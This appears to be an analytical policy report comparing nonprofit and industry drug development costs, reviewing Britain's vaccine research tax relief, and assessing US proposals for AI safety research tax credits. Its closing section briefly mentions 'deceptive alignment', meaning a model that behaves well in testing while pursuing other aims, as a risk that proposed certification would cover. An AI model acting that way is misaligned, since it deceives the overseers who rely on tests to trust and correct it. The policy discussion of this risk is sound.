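DNDi's cost estimates leave out in-kind contributions from its partners. According to DNDi's *Research and development costs* (2019), these contributions averaged 16 percent of its spending between 2006 and 2017, with those from companies averaging 12.5 percent. Adding 16 percent would raise the top of DNDi's range from €190 million to €220 million, which hardly affects the comparison with €1.2 billion. But 16 percent is an average over all of DNDi's spending, and a partner can contribute far more to a single drug, in some cases a whole Phase 1 trial.

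The compound is a bigger omission. DNDi values it at almost nothing because nobody can make money selling it for a neglected disease. That makes sense for deciding whether to take on a project, since Hoechst had spent its money decades earlier, but less sense for comparing efficiency, because a company's costs include the search for its compounds.

DNDi's estimates also leave out the cost of studies after registration and of getting a drug to patients. They count only part of a project's cost when some of the spending might help other projects too. But they include a share of DNDi's management, fundraising and advocacy costs, so not all of its choices lower the estimates.

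### What the industry figure covers

The €1.2 billion comes from the Tufts estimate, published by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016). They put the average cost of an approved drug at $1,395 million, including spending on drugs that failed. They then added the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5 percent a year, for a total of $2,558 million.

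DNDi's figures exclude the cost of capital, so they should be compared with the smaller estimate for companies, which also excludes it. *Keeping the Promise* makes this comparison, with the estimate converted to euros. Health Policy Watch's *Non-profit R&D can successfully bring new treatments for neglected diseases to market* instead compares DNDi's range with $2.6 billion. That figure includes the cost of capital, which almost doubles companies' apparent costs but doesn't reflect how well they develop drugs.

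DNDi can reasonably leave out the cost of capital when it reports its spending, because donors pay up front and expect no return. But society still loses something by waiting for a drug, because a donor could have spent the same money on bed nets ten years earlier. At 10.5 percent a year, a euro spent ten years before approval counts as €2.71, and even at 3 percent it counts as €1.34.

The Tufts estimate is also high for an industry estimate. It covers 106 drugs from ten multinational companies, which supplied the data in confidence. Public Citizen's *Pharmaceutical Research Costs* points out that the $1.4 billion starts from an average of $339 million for the human trials of one drug. DNDi's clinical work on fexinidazole cost €48 million, so most of the gap between the estimates exists before adjusting for failed drugs.

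Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used contracts for actual clinical trials instead of companies' own totals. They also separated drugs by type, which allows a comparison with anti-infectives, the drugs that treat infections:

| Estimate | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, all drugs | $1,395 million | $2,558 million |
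| Sertkaya and colleagues, all drugs | $516 million | $879 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, anti-infectives | $251 million | $379 million |
| DNDi, new chemical entities | $67 million to $213 million | No estimate |

(The DNDi figures use an exchange rate of $1.12 to the euro.)

About 12 percent of the $251 million is for studies after approval, which DNDi leaves out. Without them, an anti-infective costs a company about $220 million, only slightly more than the top of DNDi's range. The estimate is uncertain, and the confidence interval with those studies included is $167 million to $360 million. Still, comparing similar drugs and using a different study of industry costs removes most of the supposed sixfold advantage.

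A few expensive drugs can also distort average costs. In the newest industry estimate, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) studied 38 drugs that American regulators approved in 2019. Including failures and the cost of capital, the mean cost was $1.31 billion and the median was $708 million. Leaving out two very expensive drugs cut the mean by about a quarter. A PDP that compares its costs with the mean is therefore partly comparing them with the costs of a few outliers.

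### Smaller trials at similar prices

DNDi gives several reasons why its costs are low. Its staff cost at least 50 percent less than industry staff, and regulators sometimes charge it lower fees. It never wastes money by developing a good drug and then dropping it because of a poor sales forecast. It runs trials in poorer countries, where they usually cost less, and the trials can be smaller because existing treatments are often so bad that a better one is easy to recognize.

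DNDi's experience with fexinidazole suggests that trial size matters more to total cost than the cost of each patient does. DNDi spent €43.8 million from Phase 2 to registration, or about €58,000 for each of the 749 patients in the three main studies. That is about twice the $30,000 per patient that Sertkaya and colleagues give for a Phase 3 trial of an anti-infective, though it overstates the cost per trial patient because it includes registration and other late-stage work. A high cost per patient is not surprising, given the mass screening and the work on remote hospitals. The trials were affordable because they were small, whereas a company's anti-infective typically goes through about two Phase 3 trials with 575 patients in each.

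DNDi also asked the consultancy Arthur D. Little to compare its costs with those of contract research companies. Phase 2 and Phase 3 together cost DNDi €30 million to €45 million. For similar studies, the contractors would charge €34 million to €62 million, including a 15 percent mark-up but not the client's own management costs. The consultants concluded that DNDi's costs were largely in line with the contractors'. DNDi paid for the review, but the result is plausible because DNDi buys much of its work from the same kinds of firms. A drug company could probably run DNDi's trials for a similar price.

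### Calculating the cost of an approved drug

If one in ten candidates that enter a phase eventually wins approval, a developer must on average put ten through that phase for each approved drug. To find the full cost, divide the cost of each phase by the probability that a candidate entering it reaches approval, then add up the results:

cost per approved drug = C₀/P₀ + C₁/P₁ + C₂/P₂ + C₃/P₃

C₀ is the cost of preclinical work on one candidate, and C₁ to C₃ are the costs of Phases 1 to 3. Each P is the chance that a candidate entering that phase will be approved, which is the product of the success rates of that phase and all later ones.

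WHO's tropical disease research programme built the Portfolio-to-Impact model to estimate what it would cost to develop a whole set of candidates. According to *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018), the programme used data on over 25,000 candidates and checked its assumptions with more than 130 experts. Young, Bekele and colleagues (2020) revised the model with data from the Gates Foundation in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*. The worked example below uses their figures for a "simple" new chemical entity, meaning one that works in the same way as a drug already on the market. Costs are in millions of dollars.

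| Phase | Cost per candidate | Success rate | Chance of reaching the end | Cost per successful drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 5.0 | 65% | 10.5% | 47.6 |
| Phase 1 | 2.2 | 60% | 16.1% | 13.6 |
| Phase 2 | 5.8 | 39% | 26.9% | 21.6 |
| Phase 3 | 32.8 | 69% | 69% | 47.5 |
| Total | 45.8 | | | 130 |

Failures nearly triple the cost per successful drug, from $46 million to $130 million. Preclinical work on one candidate costs less than a sixth as much as a Phase 3 trial, but the two stages cost the same per successful drug because so many candidates fail in between. The model leaves out discovery, registration and manufacturing setup, so the real total would be higher.

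If 20 percent of candidates pass Phase 2 instead of 39 percent, and everything else stays the same, the cost per successful drug rises from $130 million to $209 million.

In the model, a "complex" new chemical entity, one that works in a new way, has a 20 percent chance of passing Phase 2 and is less likely than a simple one to pass the other phases. Taking one complex candidate through all the phases costs $60 million, about a third more than a simple one, but the cost per successful drug is $731 million, more than five times as much. A PDP that works on familiar types of drug will therefore look far more efficient than one that works on new types, even if both run their trials equally well.

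The formula also helps explain the low cost of adapted drugs. A Phase 3 trial of an existing drug costs $17.6 million in the model and succeeds 68 percent of the time, so a project that can start at Phase 3 costs about $26 million per success. That is within DNDi's range of €4 million to €32 million.

### Checking DNDi's range

DNDi has developed too few drugs to calculate its own failure rates. Its cost estimate instead uses rates from Nwaka and Ridley's study of partnerships' work on anti-infectives, published in 2003, when most partnerships were only a few years old. *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* (Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon, 2021) describes these rates as industry averages. The estimate therefore assumes that DNDi's drug candidates fail about as often as companies' do, so it cannot show that DNDi picks better ones.

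With these rates, a candidate has a 21.6 percent chance of getting from the start of Phase 1 to registration, and a 62 percent chance from the start of Phase 3. DNDi puts the cost of discovery and preclinical work at €10 million to €20 million, Phase 1 at €4 million to €6 million, and everything later at €30 million to €45 million. Suppose, generously, that nothing fails before Phase 1 and that all the later spending falls in Phase 3 or registration. The lowest and highest costs, in millions of euros, are then

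(10 + 4) ÷ 0.216 + 30 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 113

(20 + 6) ÷ 0.216 + 45 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 193

The second result matches the top of DNDi's range, but the first is nearly twice the bottom. A project seems to cost €60 million when it goes as smoothly as fexinidazole, which cost €55 million and, by DNDi's own account, had much less attrition than usual. DNDi says its leishmaniasis projects are failing at closer to the normal rate. If preclinical failures are also counted, the range becomes roughly €150 million to €270 million, which includes the $220 million estimate for an anti-infective developed by a company.

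DNDi previously estimated that developing a new chemical entity costs €100 million to €150 million. The newer range starts lower and ends higher, which seems right given how little anyone knows about failed projects.

### A comparison across several nonprofits

Vieira and colleagues made the most serious attempt to compare nonprofit developers with the industry. In 2019 they contacted 48 organizations, including all 16 PDPs in a database of neglected-disease products. Twenty-three did not reply, 12 declined and 13 took part. They obtained data for eight organizations, covering 83 products, but left the 46 vaccines and diagnostic tests out of the comparison because these had too few sources to keep the organizations anonymous.

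They compared the remaining figures with the Portfolio-to-Impact model, on the assumption that most of its data came from companies:

| | Nonprofits | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a simple new chemical entity | $51.9 million | $45.8 million |
| Cost of a complex new chemical entity | $54.0 million | $58.9 million |
| Time for a simple one | 9.7 years | 10.9 years |
| Time for a complex one | 10.9 years | 11.1 years |

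The nonprofits' costs were 13 percent higher for simple drugs and 8 percent lower for complex ones. These figures cover one candidate that gets through every phase and exclude spending on candidates that fail.

The samples were tiny. The cost of Phase 3 for simple drugs came from two data points, and no phase had more than eight. For complex drugs, the preclinical and Phase 3 times each came from one. A single unusual trial could have reversed any of these results. The organizations also chose whether to take part, and those with good figures had more reason to do so. Vieira and colleagues rightly presented the similarity as a hypothesis to test.

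The study also included interviews with 20 people, nearly all of whom worked for the organizations it covered. They gave five reasons why nonprofits might have lower costs, such as smaller trials and lower prices from suppliers, and three why they might have higher ones, such as training staff at hospitals. They also gave seven reasons why nonprofits might be slower, including a lack of funding and long negotiations for compounds, and none why they might be faster. This doesn't fit well with the similar times in the table, and it is hard to know which to believe.

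Vieira and colleagues did not use the organizations' data on failure rates. Some organizations gave no rates, and the others calculated them in different ways. Most also had so few projects that one or two more successes would have greatly changed the rate. In the worked example, lowering the Phase 2 success rate for a simple drug from 39 percent to 32 percent would add as much to the cost of a successful drug as making every phase 13 percent more expensive. Researchers would need results from several hundred Phase 2 candidates to tell those two success rates apart with reasonable confidence.

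The comparison also depends on the choice of model, because this model's costs are at the low end of the estimates for industry. A Phase 3 programme for a new chemical entity costs $33 million to $36 million in the model, while the Tufts estimate for the same phase is $255 million. Nonprofits are no cheaper per candidate if the model is accurate for companies, but much cheaper if the Tufts estimate is accurate. In the second case, the difference is mostly because nonprofits run smaller trials for different diseases.

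A model built on averages may not suit a particular PDP either. *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* (Gunn, Bandara and colleagues, 2019) warns that the model's assumptions come from many diseases, including non-communicable ones. The model also assumes that a candidate never has to go back a phase, for example to change its formulation.

### Earlier spending figures

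Moran's 2005 study contains the earliest evidence that partnerships might develop drugs cheaply. From 2000 to 2004, partnerships spent $112 million on more than 40 drug projects, including those that had failed by then. This total excludes WHO's tropical disease research programme, which had no figures available. Moran compared the total with an older Tufts estimate of what a company spends to develop one drug, which was $403 million, or $802 million including the cost of capital.

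The $112 million comes to less than $3 million per project, but it paid for a portfolio that was mostly unfinished. Only ten of the projects had reached clinical trials, and four of those were in Phase 3. In the worked example, Phase 3 makes up 72 percent of the cost of taking one candidate to the end. So most of the partnerships' spending, and probably many of their failures, were still to come.

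One of Moran's comparisons is fairer. Some companies told her that they could take a new compound for a neglected disease from discovery to the start of trials for about $50 million. MMV's synthetic peroxide project, a malaria drug from university laboratories made by the Indian firm Ranbaxy, reached Phase 1 trials for $11.5 million. This suggests that a partnership can do early research cheaply by combining universities with a manufacturer in a poorer country. But it is a single project that had gone well so far. Confidentiality agreements also prevented Moran from publishing many of the costs of projects with company partners, so the costs she published were mainly those of cheaper projects.

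Others have divided a PDP's whole budget by the number of its products. An article in Nature noted that DNDi had produced six treatments for $290 million, about a quarter of the cost of one company drug. Endpoints News' *A radically inexpensive, non-profit approach can transform drug R&D* responded sceptically. None of the six was a new chemical entity, since DNDi's first came in 2018. It makes little sense to compare the cost of combining two old drugs with the cost of inventing one.

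The same method can make DNDi look expensive. In its first 15 years it raised over €550 million and delivered seven adapted treatments and one new chemical entity, fexinidazole. If the seven treatments cost €32 million each, the top of DNDi's range, that leaves more than €320 million for fexinidazole. This is unfair too, because the money also paid for acoziborole, GARDP's early years and other work that had not yet produced a drug. A PDP's total budget is a useful measure of cost only after it has finished many projects.

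### Better evidence on priorities than on cost

More open accounts would help settle the question. Médecins Sans Frontières has published a template that divides the cost of a trial into 27 categories. Science|Business' *Call to disclose investment in clinical trials to combat high drug prices* reports that the charity hopes nonprofits and public bodies will disclose their costs first and put pressure on companies to follow. A proposed American law, the Pharmaceutical Research Transparency Act, would require drug developers to publish detailed trial costs. PDPs would also need to report how many candidates entered each phase and how many failed, and to pool these numbers, because no single PDP has enough projects. Donors pay for nearly all of this work and could make this reporting a condition of their grants.

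For now, it is reasonable to think that a PDP pays about as much as a company would for the same work, although it may save on staff and overheads, and its donors do not expect a return. It would be a mistake to promise donors that a PDP can make a typical new drug for a sixth of what a company would spend.

There is much better evidence that PDPs choose different drugs. Hoechst dropped fexinidazole and Chiron did not want to pay for pretomanid's development, while nonprofits took both to approval. Moran also found that 49 percent of partnership projects aimed at a new compound that worked in a new way, compared with 8 percent of the drugs that companies had developed alone. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets projects under way against finished drugs and the most ambitious projects fail most often. Moran did not think failures could explain the whole difference, though.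 By then, companies working with partners or planning to were pursuing equally ambitious projects.

For a donor who wants a drug that no company will develop, the drug has to be worth its cost, even if a PDP is no cheaper than the industry. The donor should budget near or above the top of DNDi's range for a new molecule, and considerably more if the drug works in a way that nobody has tried before.

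## The British tax relief for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV research

Britain helped pay for the launch of MMV in 1999, but it also wanted drug companies to do more of this research themselves. From 2003 to 2017 it offered them a tax subsidy called vaccine research relief, which covered drugs as well as vaccines for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

The idea came from a Treasury study of tax options, which a minister described to Parliament in January 2001 (Hansard, 2001). Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury, announced the incentive at a London conference on child poverty. BioCentury's *U.K. to provide developing country-related incentives* reports that he was willing to extend it to research outside Britain, but only if companies committed to drugs that "truly meet the needs of the poor and sick".

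During the consultation, people suggested adding other diseases, including sleeping sickness (minister's reply in Hansard 2002), but the government kept to the original three. For AIDS treatments, the relief covered only the strains of HIV most common in developing countries, presumably to avoid subsidizing drugs that companies were already selling to rich countries. Companies could claim for spending from 22 April 2003.

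### How an extra deduction works

A company pays corporation tax on its profit, which is its income minus its costs. An extra deduction lets it subtract more than it actually spent, so its taxable profit is smaller than its real profit. The saving is

tax saved = tax rate × extra deduction × spending

The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), gives an example in its *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual*. An imaginary large company, Festival Pharmaceuticals, spends £4 million on research into a malaria treatment in the year to June 2005. It deducts the £4 million as it would any other cost. The general relief for research by large companies lets it deduct another 25 percent, or £1 million. Vaccine research relief adds a further 50 percent, or £2 million, for a total deduction of £7 million.

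The main rate of corporation tax was then 30 percent (HM Treasury, *Budget 2002*, 2002), so the £2 million deduction saved Festival £0.6 million, or 15 percent of what it spent on the research. The general relief, which applied to research on any disease, saved it another £0.3 million.

The *Finance Act 2008* cut the extra deduction to 40 percent for spending from August of that year. The corporation tax rate also fell, to 28 percent in 2008 and 20 percent by 2015. A deduction is worth less when the tax rate is lower, so these cuts, which were meant to help business in general, also made the relief less valuable. By the time the relief ended, the extra deduction saved a company 8 percent of what it spent on qualifying research.

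### Projects with almost no revenue

If the government pays a fraction s of the cost, a firm goes ahead when p × R > (1 − s) × C. For the original relief, s is slightly more than 15 percent, because the company pays tax on its sales but not on the tax it saves, so a pound of tax saved is worth more than a pound of sales.

Let t be the tax rate and e the extra deduction, and suppose the company has enough profit from other products to use all its deductions. It gains from the project if

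(1 − t) × (p × R − C) + t × e × C > 0

The first term is the expected profit or loss after ordinary tax, and the second is the saving from the extra deduction. Rearranging gives the same rule as before, with

s = t × e ÷ (1 − t)

At the original rates this is 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or 21 percent. The table follows Festival's £4 million of research through the later changes.

| Spending in | Extra deduction | Tax rate | Tax saved on £4 million | Expected revenue needed, as a share of cost |
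|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 50% | 30% | £600,000 | 79% |
| Late 2008 | 40% | 28% | £448,000 | 84% |
| 2016 | 40% | 20% | £320,000 | 90% |

The relief could change a company's decision only if the project would otherwise fall slightly short of breaking even. In 2005 that meant a project with expected revenue between 79 and 100 percent of its cost. A malaria drug that travellers would also buy might be in that range, and so might a project that a large company is somewhat inclined to take on for its reputation.

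Most drugs for the very poor are far from breaking even. A company that spent £100 million developing a drug with expected revenue of £10 million would lose £90 million before tax and, at a 30 percent tax rate, £63 million after it. Vaccine research relief at its most generous would cut that loss by £15 million, to £48 million. To break even, the company would need an extra deduction of 210 percent of the development cost, or 360 percent at a 20 percent tax rate.

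The relief also did nothing about what happened after the research. WHO's expert group on research funding pointed out in its 2012 report that tax breaks did not deal with patents, prices or supply in developing countries. Brown had wanted commitments from companies on these issues, and DNDi writes such commitments into its contracts.

### Cash for small firms and relief for gifts

A small biotech company often has no profits to tax, so an extra deduction does not help it straight away. The government let small and medium-sized firms give up the resulting loss in exchange for cash, at 16 percent of the loss. In another of HMRC's examples, Inventions Unlimited spends £3 million on an HIV vaccine in a year when it makes a loss. It receives

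16% × 50% × £3 million = £240,000

This is 8 percent of the cost, about half the share of its spending that Festival saved. The general credit for small firms brought another £720,000, so the company still had to raise just over £2 million. It also could no longer set the surrendered loss against future profits.

The money also came late, because companies claimed it in their tax returns, which they could file up to a year after the accounting period ended. Knowledge Ecology International's *Comparative Review of Innovative Financing Proposals for Health R&D* describes most small companies as living "hand-to-mouth", so they need money during the research and cannot afford to work without profit. A PDP that pays their costs during a project suits these companies much better than a partial refund.

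Until 2008, a company could also claim the extra deduction on gifts to charities, universities and scientific research associations for research on the three diseases. A drug company that gave a university £1 million for malaria research in 2005 could save an extra £150,000 in tax. HMRC required the research to relate to the company's own trade, so a bank could not claim for the same gift. This part of the relief could most easily have supported nonprofit research, but it ended for gifts made from 1 August 2008. After that, companies could claim for work by a charity or university only if they hired it as a subcontractor.

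### From the 2008 changes to abolition

The government changed several other rules in 2008. It extended the relief to more clinical trial costs, which probably helped, but it also added restrictions. HMRC limited total aid to any one project to €7.5 million and refused claims from small companies in serious financial trouble. At 12 percent of costs, a project would reach that limit after €62.5 million of spending, or sooner if other aid counted towards it. A large vaccine trial can easily cost more than that.

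Section 30 of the 2008 act, *Vaccine research relief* (2008), also required large companies to sign a new declaration that the relief had increased the amount, scope or speed of their research, or their spending on it. The declaration was meant to address additionality, the share of subsidized research that would not have happened without the subsidy. But each company judged for itself whether it met the requirement, and a slight increase in the speed of a project was enough.

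The relief was state aid, so Britain needed the European Commission's approval. The Official Journal of the European Union (2008) lists a planned cost of £20 million a year and puts the aid at 12 percent of spending, which is a 40 percent deduction at a 30 percent tax rate. These figures imply that the government budgeted for about £167 million of qualifying research a year.

Small firms lost vaccine research relief altogether in April 2012. The government withdrew it so that it could raise their general research deduction from 100 to 125 percent and stay within European limits on state aid, according to its note on the change, *Research and Development Tax Relief*. A small firm working on malaria still got the higher general deduction, which was available to small firms in any field of research.

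In March 2016 the government announced that it would abolish what was left of the relief. Its policy paper, *Vaccine research relief* (2016), reports that fewer than ten companies a year were claiming it. The government took this as a sign that the relief had little influence on companies' research decisions, and argued that direct spending programmes such as the new Ross Fund were "more effective and flexible". The relief ended for spending from 1 April 2017, the day after the Commission's approval ran out.

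The government expected abolition to save nothing in the 2017 to 2018 tax year and a "negligible" amount in each of the next three. The fall in the tax rate cannot explain why the cost was so far below £20 million, because the same £167 million of research would still have cost about £13 million a year with relief worth 8 percent of spending instead of 12. The planned figure may have been too high, since a government has little reason to seek approval for too small a budget, and it also covered small firms. Even so, large companies were claiming for much less research than the government had once allowed for.

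### The Ross Fund and grants to partnerships

In November 2015 the Treasury announced the Ross Fund, a £1 billion programme named after Ronald Ross, who discovered that mosquitoes transmit malaria. The aid and health departments were to run it. *The Ross Fund* (2016), the government's description, lists three areas for research: resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, neglected tropical diseases, and diseases that could cause epidemics, such as Ebola. The government announced more detail on its malaria work alongside the fund.

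The fund was therefore a loose replacement for the relief. Its three areas did not include HIV, but sleeping sickness, which the relief had excluded, could now qualify. The description gives no amount for PDPs, and some of the £1 billion was for delivering products, so the whole sum cannot be treated as money for research or for nonprofits. Rogerson (2015), in *Right Idea on Ross Malaria Funding, Wrong Execution*, also doubted that Britain needed a new fund. He preferred widening the mandate of the Global Fund, an international body that already paid for malaria programmes, to include research.

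In 2013, before the Ross Fund, the aid department promised nine PDPs, including DNDi and MMV, a total of £138 million over five years, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *DFID to invest £138 million over 5 years into 9 public-private partnerships* (2013). That is about £28 million a year, compared with the £20 million once planned for the relief and the negligible sum it was costing by 2016. Britain was already relying mainly on direct grants, and ending the relief changed very little.

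Direct spending is easier to increase than a tax relief, but also easier to cut. Five years after the government called direct spending more effective, Britain reduced its grants to PDPs by two-thirds. A tax relief stays in the law until Parliament changes it, which could be valuable for research that takes more than a decade, but this relief was not very stable either. The Treasury had said in 2002 that a research credit must be stable so that companies could rely on it. A large company that started a malaria project in 2003 would have seen the rate cut after five years and the relief abolished after fourteen.

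### What the low take-up shows

The government's 2016 paper contains no estimate of how much additional research the relief produced. WHO's expert group came closest to an independent verdict when it called the British scheme's lack of impact "notable". The group preferred pooled funds, direct grants to companies, prizes and patent pools. But it was comparing many proposals against general criteria, and its assessment includes no figures for British claims or spending.

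The British government often doesn't evaluate its tax reliefs properly. The National Audit Office's *Tax measures to encourage economic growth* (2024) counts 341 non-structural reliefs, broadly those meant to help particular groups or encourage particular behaviour, of which only 25 had been evaluated since 2015. The government took more care over its grants. In Boulton, Meredith and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Product Development Partnerships (PDP) funding activities*, four consultants reviewed what a diagnostics partnership, a vaccine partnership and DNDi achieved with British and German money between 2009 and 2013.

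Having fewer than ten claimants does not necessarily mean the relief failed, because few large companies work on these diseases. Moran found large companies on only 32 neglected-disease drug projects worldwide at the end of 2004. If most of the eligible companies in Britain were claiming, take-up was high, though the number of claimants would still not show whether they did more research as a result.

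The count also comes from the end of the scheme, when small firms could no longer claim and the relief was worth about half its original value, so it is not good evidence of how companies responded in 2004.

Paperwork may have put some companies off, since a saving of 8 percent on a small project might not justify a separate claim. The declaration may also have deterred claims, because a company that was going to do the research anyway could not honestly sign it. If companies took it seriously, low take-up would partly mean that the rule was rightly excluding such claims.

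The biggest problem is the lack of a control group. Research on neglected diseases was growing around the world when the relief began, mainly because of the partnerships, so comparing British research before and after 2003 would not show whether the relief had any effect. A better test would compare British companies' work on the three eligible diseases with their work on diseases that the government left out, such as sleeping sickness. If research on the eligible diseases had grown faster after 2003, the relief might be part of the reason. But there are so few companies that one firm's decision to open or close a laboratory could easily outweigh any effect of the relief.

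The relief did have one advantage over a grant programme, because it cost almost nothing when companies did not respond. Relabelling, in which companies reclassify existing spending to qualify for a subsidy, also seems unlikely to have been widespread, since that would have made the relief more expensive.

### Tax credits for products that can be sold

The evidence on research tax credits in general is much better, and it is mostly favourable. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) studied another British change from August 2008, when the government doubled the size limits for the more generous small-firm version of its general research relief. The limit on a firm's assets, for example, rose from €43 million to €86 million.

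The asset limit created something close to an experiment, because firms with assets just below €86 million were much like those just above it, but only the firms below could get the better rate. The researchers sorted firms by their assets in 2007, before most had any reason to adjust their size to the new rule, and linked their tax records to patents filed around the world. Counting patents helps with the problem of relabelling, because a firm that only reclassifies other spending as research will not invent anything new.

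The change led firms below the limit to file about 76 percent more patents, and the effect lasted for up to seven years. These firms had started from only about one patent for every 15 firms, so the increase was one extra patent for every 20 firms. Other firms working on similar technologies also became more inventive. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that between 2006 and 2011 the general relief produced about $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers.

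The effect was strongest in firms that were short of money, and studies from several other countries also found that smaller firms responded more. In China, however, about 30 percent of the extra research reported after a tax cut was other spending relabelled as research, though the rest was real.

These results make it harder to blame the failure of vaccine research relief on a low rate alone. The 2008 change cut the cost of research for newly eligible firms by about a fifth, and vaccine research relief was originally worth almost the same, 21 percent. A discount of that size can evidently have a large effect on firms that expect to sell what they invent. By 2016, however, vaccine research relief was worth only 10 percent and went only to large companies, which are less likely to be short of cash.

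Applying the $2 figure to malaria would be a mistake. The firms in the study were working on ordinary commercial products, and many presumably had projects that were almost worth doing or that they could not quite afford. A tax credit is an effective way to get such projects started. For a disease whose patients cannot pay, there may be no projects that close to going ahead, in which case a 20 percent discount would not lead to any new research.

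The government was therefore probably right to abolish the relief, although its argument from low take-up was weak. The stronger reason is the (1 − s) condition, together with Moran's evidence that large companies did not expect to profit from this work and that small ones usually needed someone to cover all their costs. A higher rate and continued access for small firms would have led to some more research, most likely on products with at least a few paying customers. For other products, the government would have had to pay nearly all the costs, and a grant makes more sense in that case because it gives the government a say in which drug it funds.

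## Proposals for tax credits on AI safety research

AI safety research, like malaria research, benefits many people who will never pay for it. Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would use tax credits to make this research cheaper for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### A 25 percent credit for frontier developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo that the advocacy group released in March 2025, proposes a credit of 25 percent for qualifying research. A credit comes off the tax bill itself, so it is worth much more than a deduction of the same size. A company would have to meet three conditions:

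- It must spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before.
- It must publish its findings, though it can hold back details for security reasons.
- It must maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it assesses the risks of its models and what it does about them.

Qualifying research would fall into eight areas: governance, security against attacks, safety (such as fail-safes), fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

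The group's main example of the problem is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent.

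Americans for Responsible Innovation hoped to get the credit into the 2025 budget bill, and Axios reported that the group was about to lobby Republicans for it. The bill became law with a more generous deduction for all kinds of research. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists four federal research credits, none for AI safety.

### Research credits, consumer credits and recapture

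The second proposal is *Racing to Safety*, published in the SMU Law Review in 2026 by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama. They argue that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI systems powerful than on making them safe. They would combine a tax credit for safety research with one for customers who buy safe AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

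The customer credit is modeled on the American tax breaks for efficient appliances. A business that subscribed to a certified AI service might get a tax credit of 10 percent of what it paid. Arbel thinks this would influence foreign developers too, because they would want their products to qualify.

A credit for customers could also cost far more than the research credit. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all its customers qualified, a 10 percent credit would cost $1.7 billion a quarter for Anthropic alone. The real cost would be lower because many customers are presumably abroad or pay no American tax, but most of the money would still go to customers who would have bought the service anyway. The credit would, however, give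 developers a strong reason to get certified.

Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in testing while pursuing other aims. He accepts that there is no full set of criteria yet and would start with basic requirements, then update them once or twice a year.

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, proposed an earlier, tougher version of the plan, with escalating tax penalties for developers that failed to meet safety standards. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the penalties included a surcharge for preventable risks and the loss of earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure. The published article's summary still includes recapture as one of the main mechanisms but does not mention the penalties.

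### Whether incentives are easier to pass

Arbel argues that Congress will not pass safety mandates in the near future but might pass rewards. He calls such rewards "catalytic regulation" and includes tax credits, government purchasing preferences and a presidential medal for safety research. A senator can support a tax credit as an investment in American leadership without arguing for restrictions on American companies. Rewards might also help later regulation, because nobody can write a good safety standard until researchers know what works.

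It is reasonable to argue that a tax credit would be easier to pass than a mandate, and Axios reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on AI. But a credit may still be hard to pass. The 2025 budget bill was a good test because it was full of business tax breaks and came from the party that was supposed to prefer incentives, yet it left out the safety credit. This one failure does not prove much, since the group proposed the credit only months before the bill passed.

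Some Republicans have also become willing to propose mandates. In 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. Other members of Congress have considered different subsidies. American Action Forum describes an AI bill with a 50 percent credit for training employees in cybersecurity, and Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* describes a bill that would fund grants for safety research.

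The political advantage also applies only to the parts of the plan that benefit companies. Narotzki expects companies to lobby against penalties, argue for weak standards and perhaps threaten to move abroad. They would have the same reasons to oppose recapture.

### What each dollar of new research would cost

Suppose a developer's qualifying spending rises from $100 million to $120 million in the first year of the credit, but it would have spent $115 million anyway. The credit has produced $5 million of new research. What the government pays for each dollar of it is

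credit paid ÷ (actual spending − spending without the credit)

A 25 percent credit costs $5 million, or $1 for each dollar of new research, if it applies only to the increase in qualifying spending, and $30 million, or $6 for each dollar of new research, if it applies to all qualifying spending.

The memo's wording could mean a credit on all qualifying spending or only on the increase over the previous year. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, gives the example of an imaginary company, Matrix, with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying spending. It calculates the credit as 25 percent of the full $40 million, so the proposed credit applies to all qualifying spending, provided that the total exceeds the previous year's.

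But Haykel then treats the resulting $10 million as tax-free income. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 percent, that saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. This is less than the 8 percent that Britain's relief for malaria research was worth in its last year. Haykel offers the exemption only as one example of how the credit could work. The group probably intends a full credit, since it describes the incentive as substantial, but legislators would have to specify in a bill which of the two they meant.

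| Version | Cost to the government | Cost per dollar of new research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on the increase | $5 million | $1.00 |
| 25% credit on all spending | $30 million | $6.00 |
| 25% of all spending exempt from tax | $6.3 million | $1.26 |

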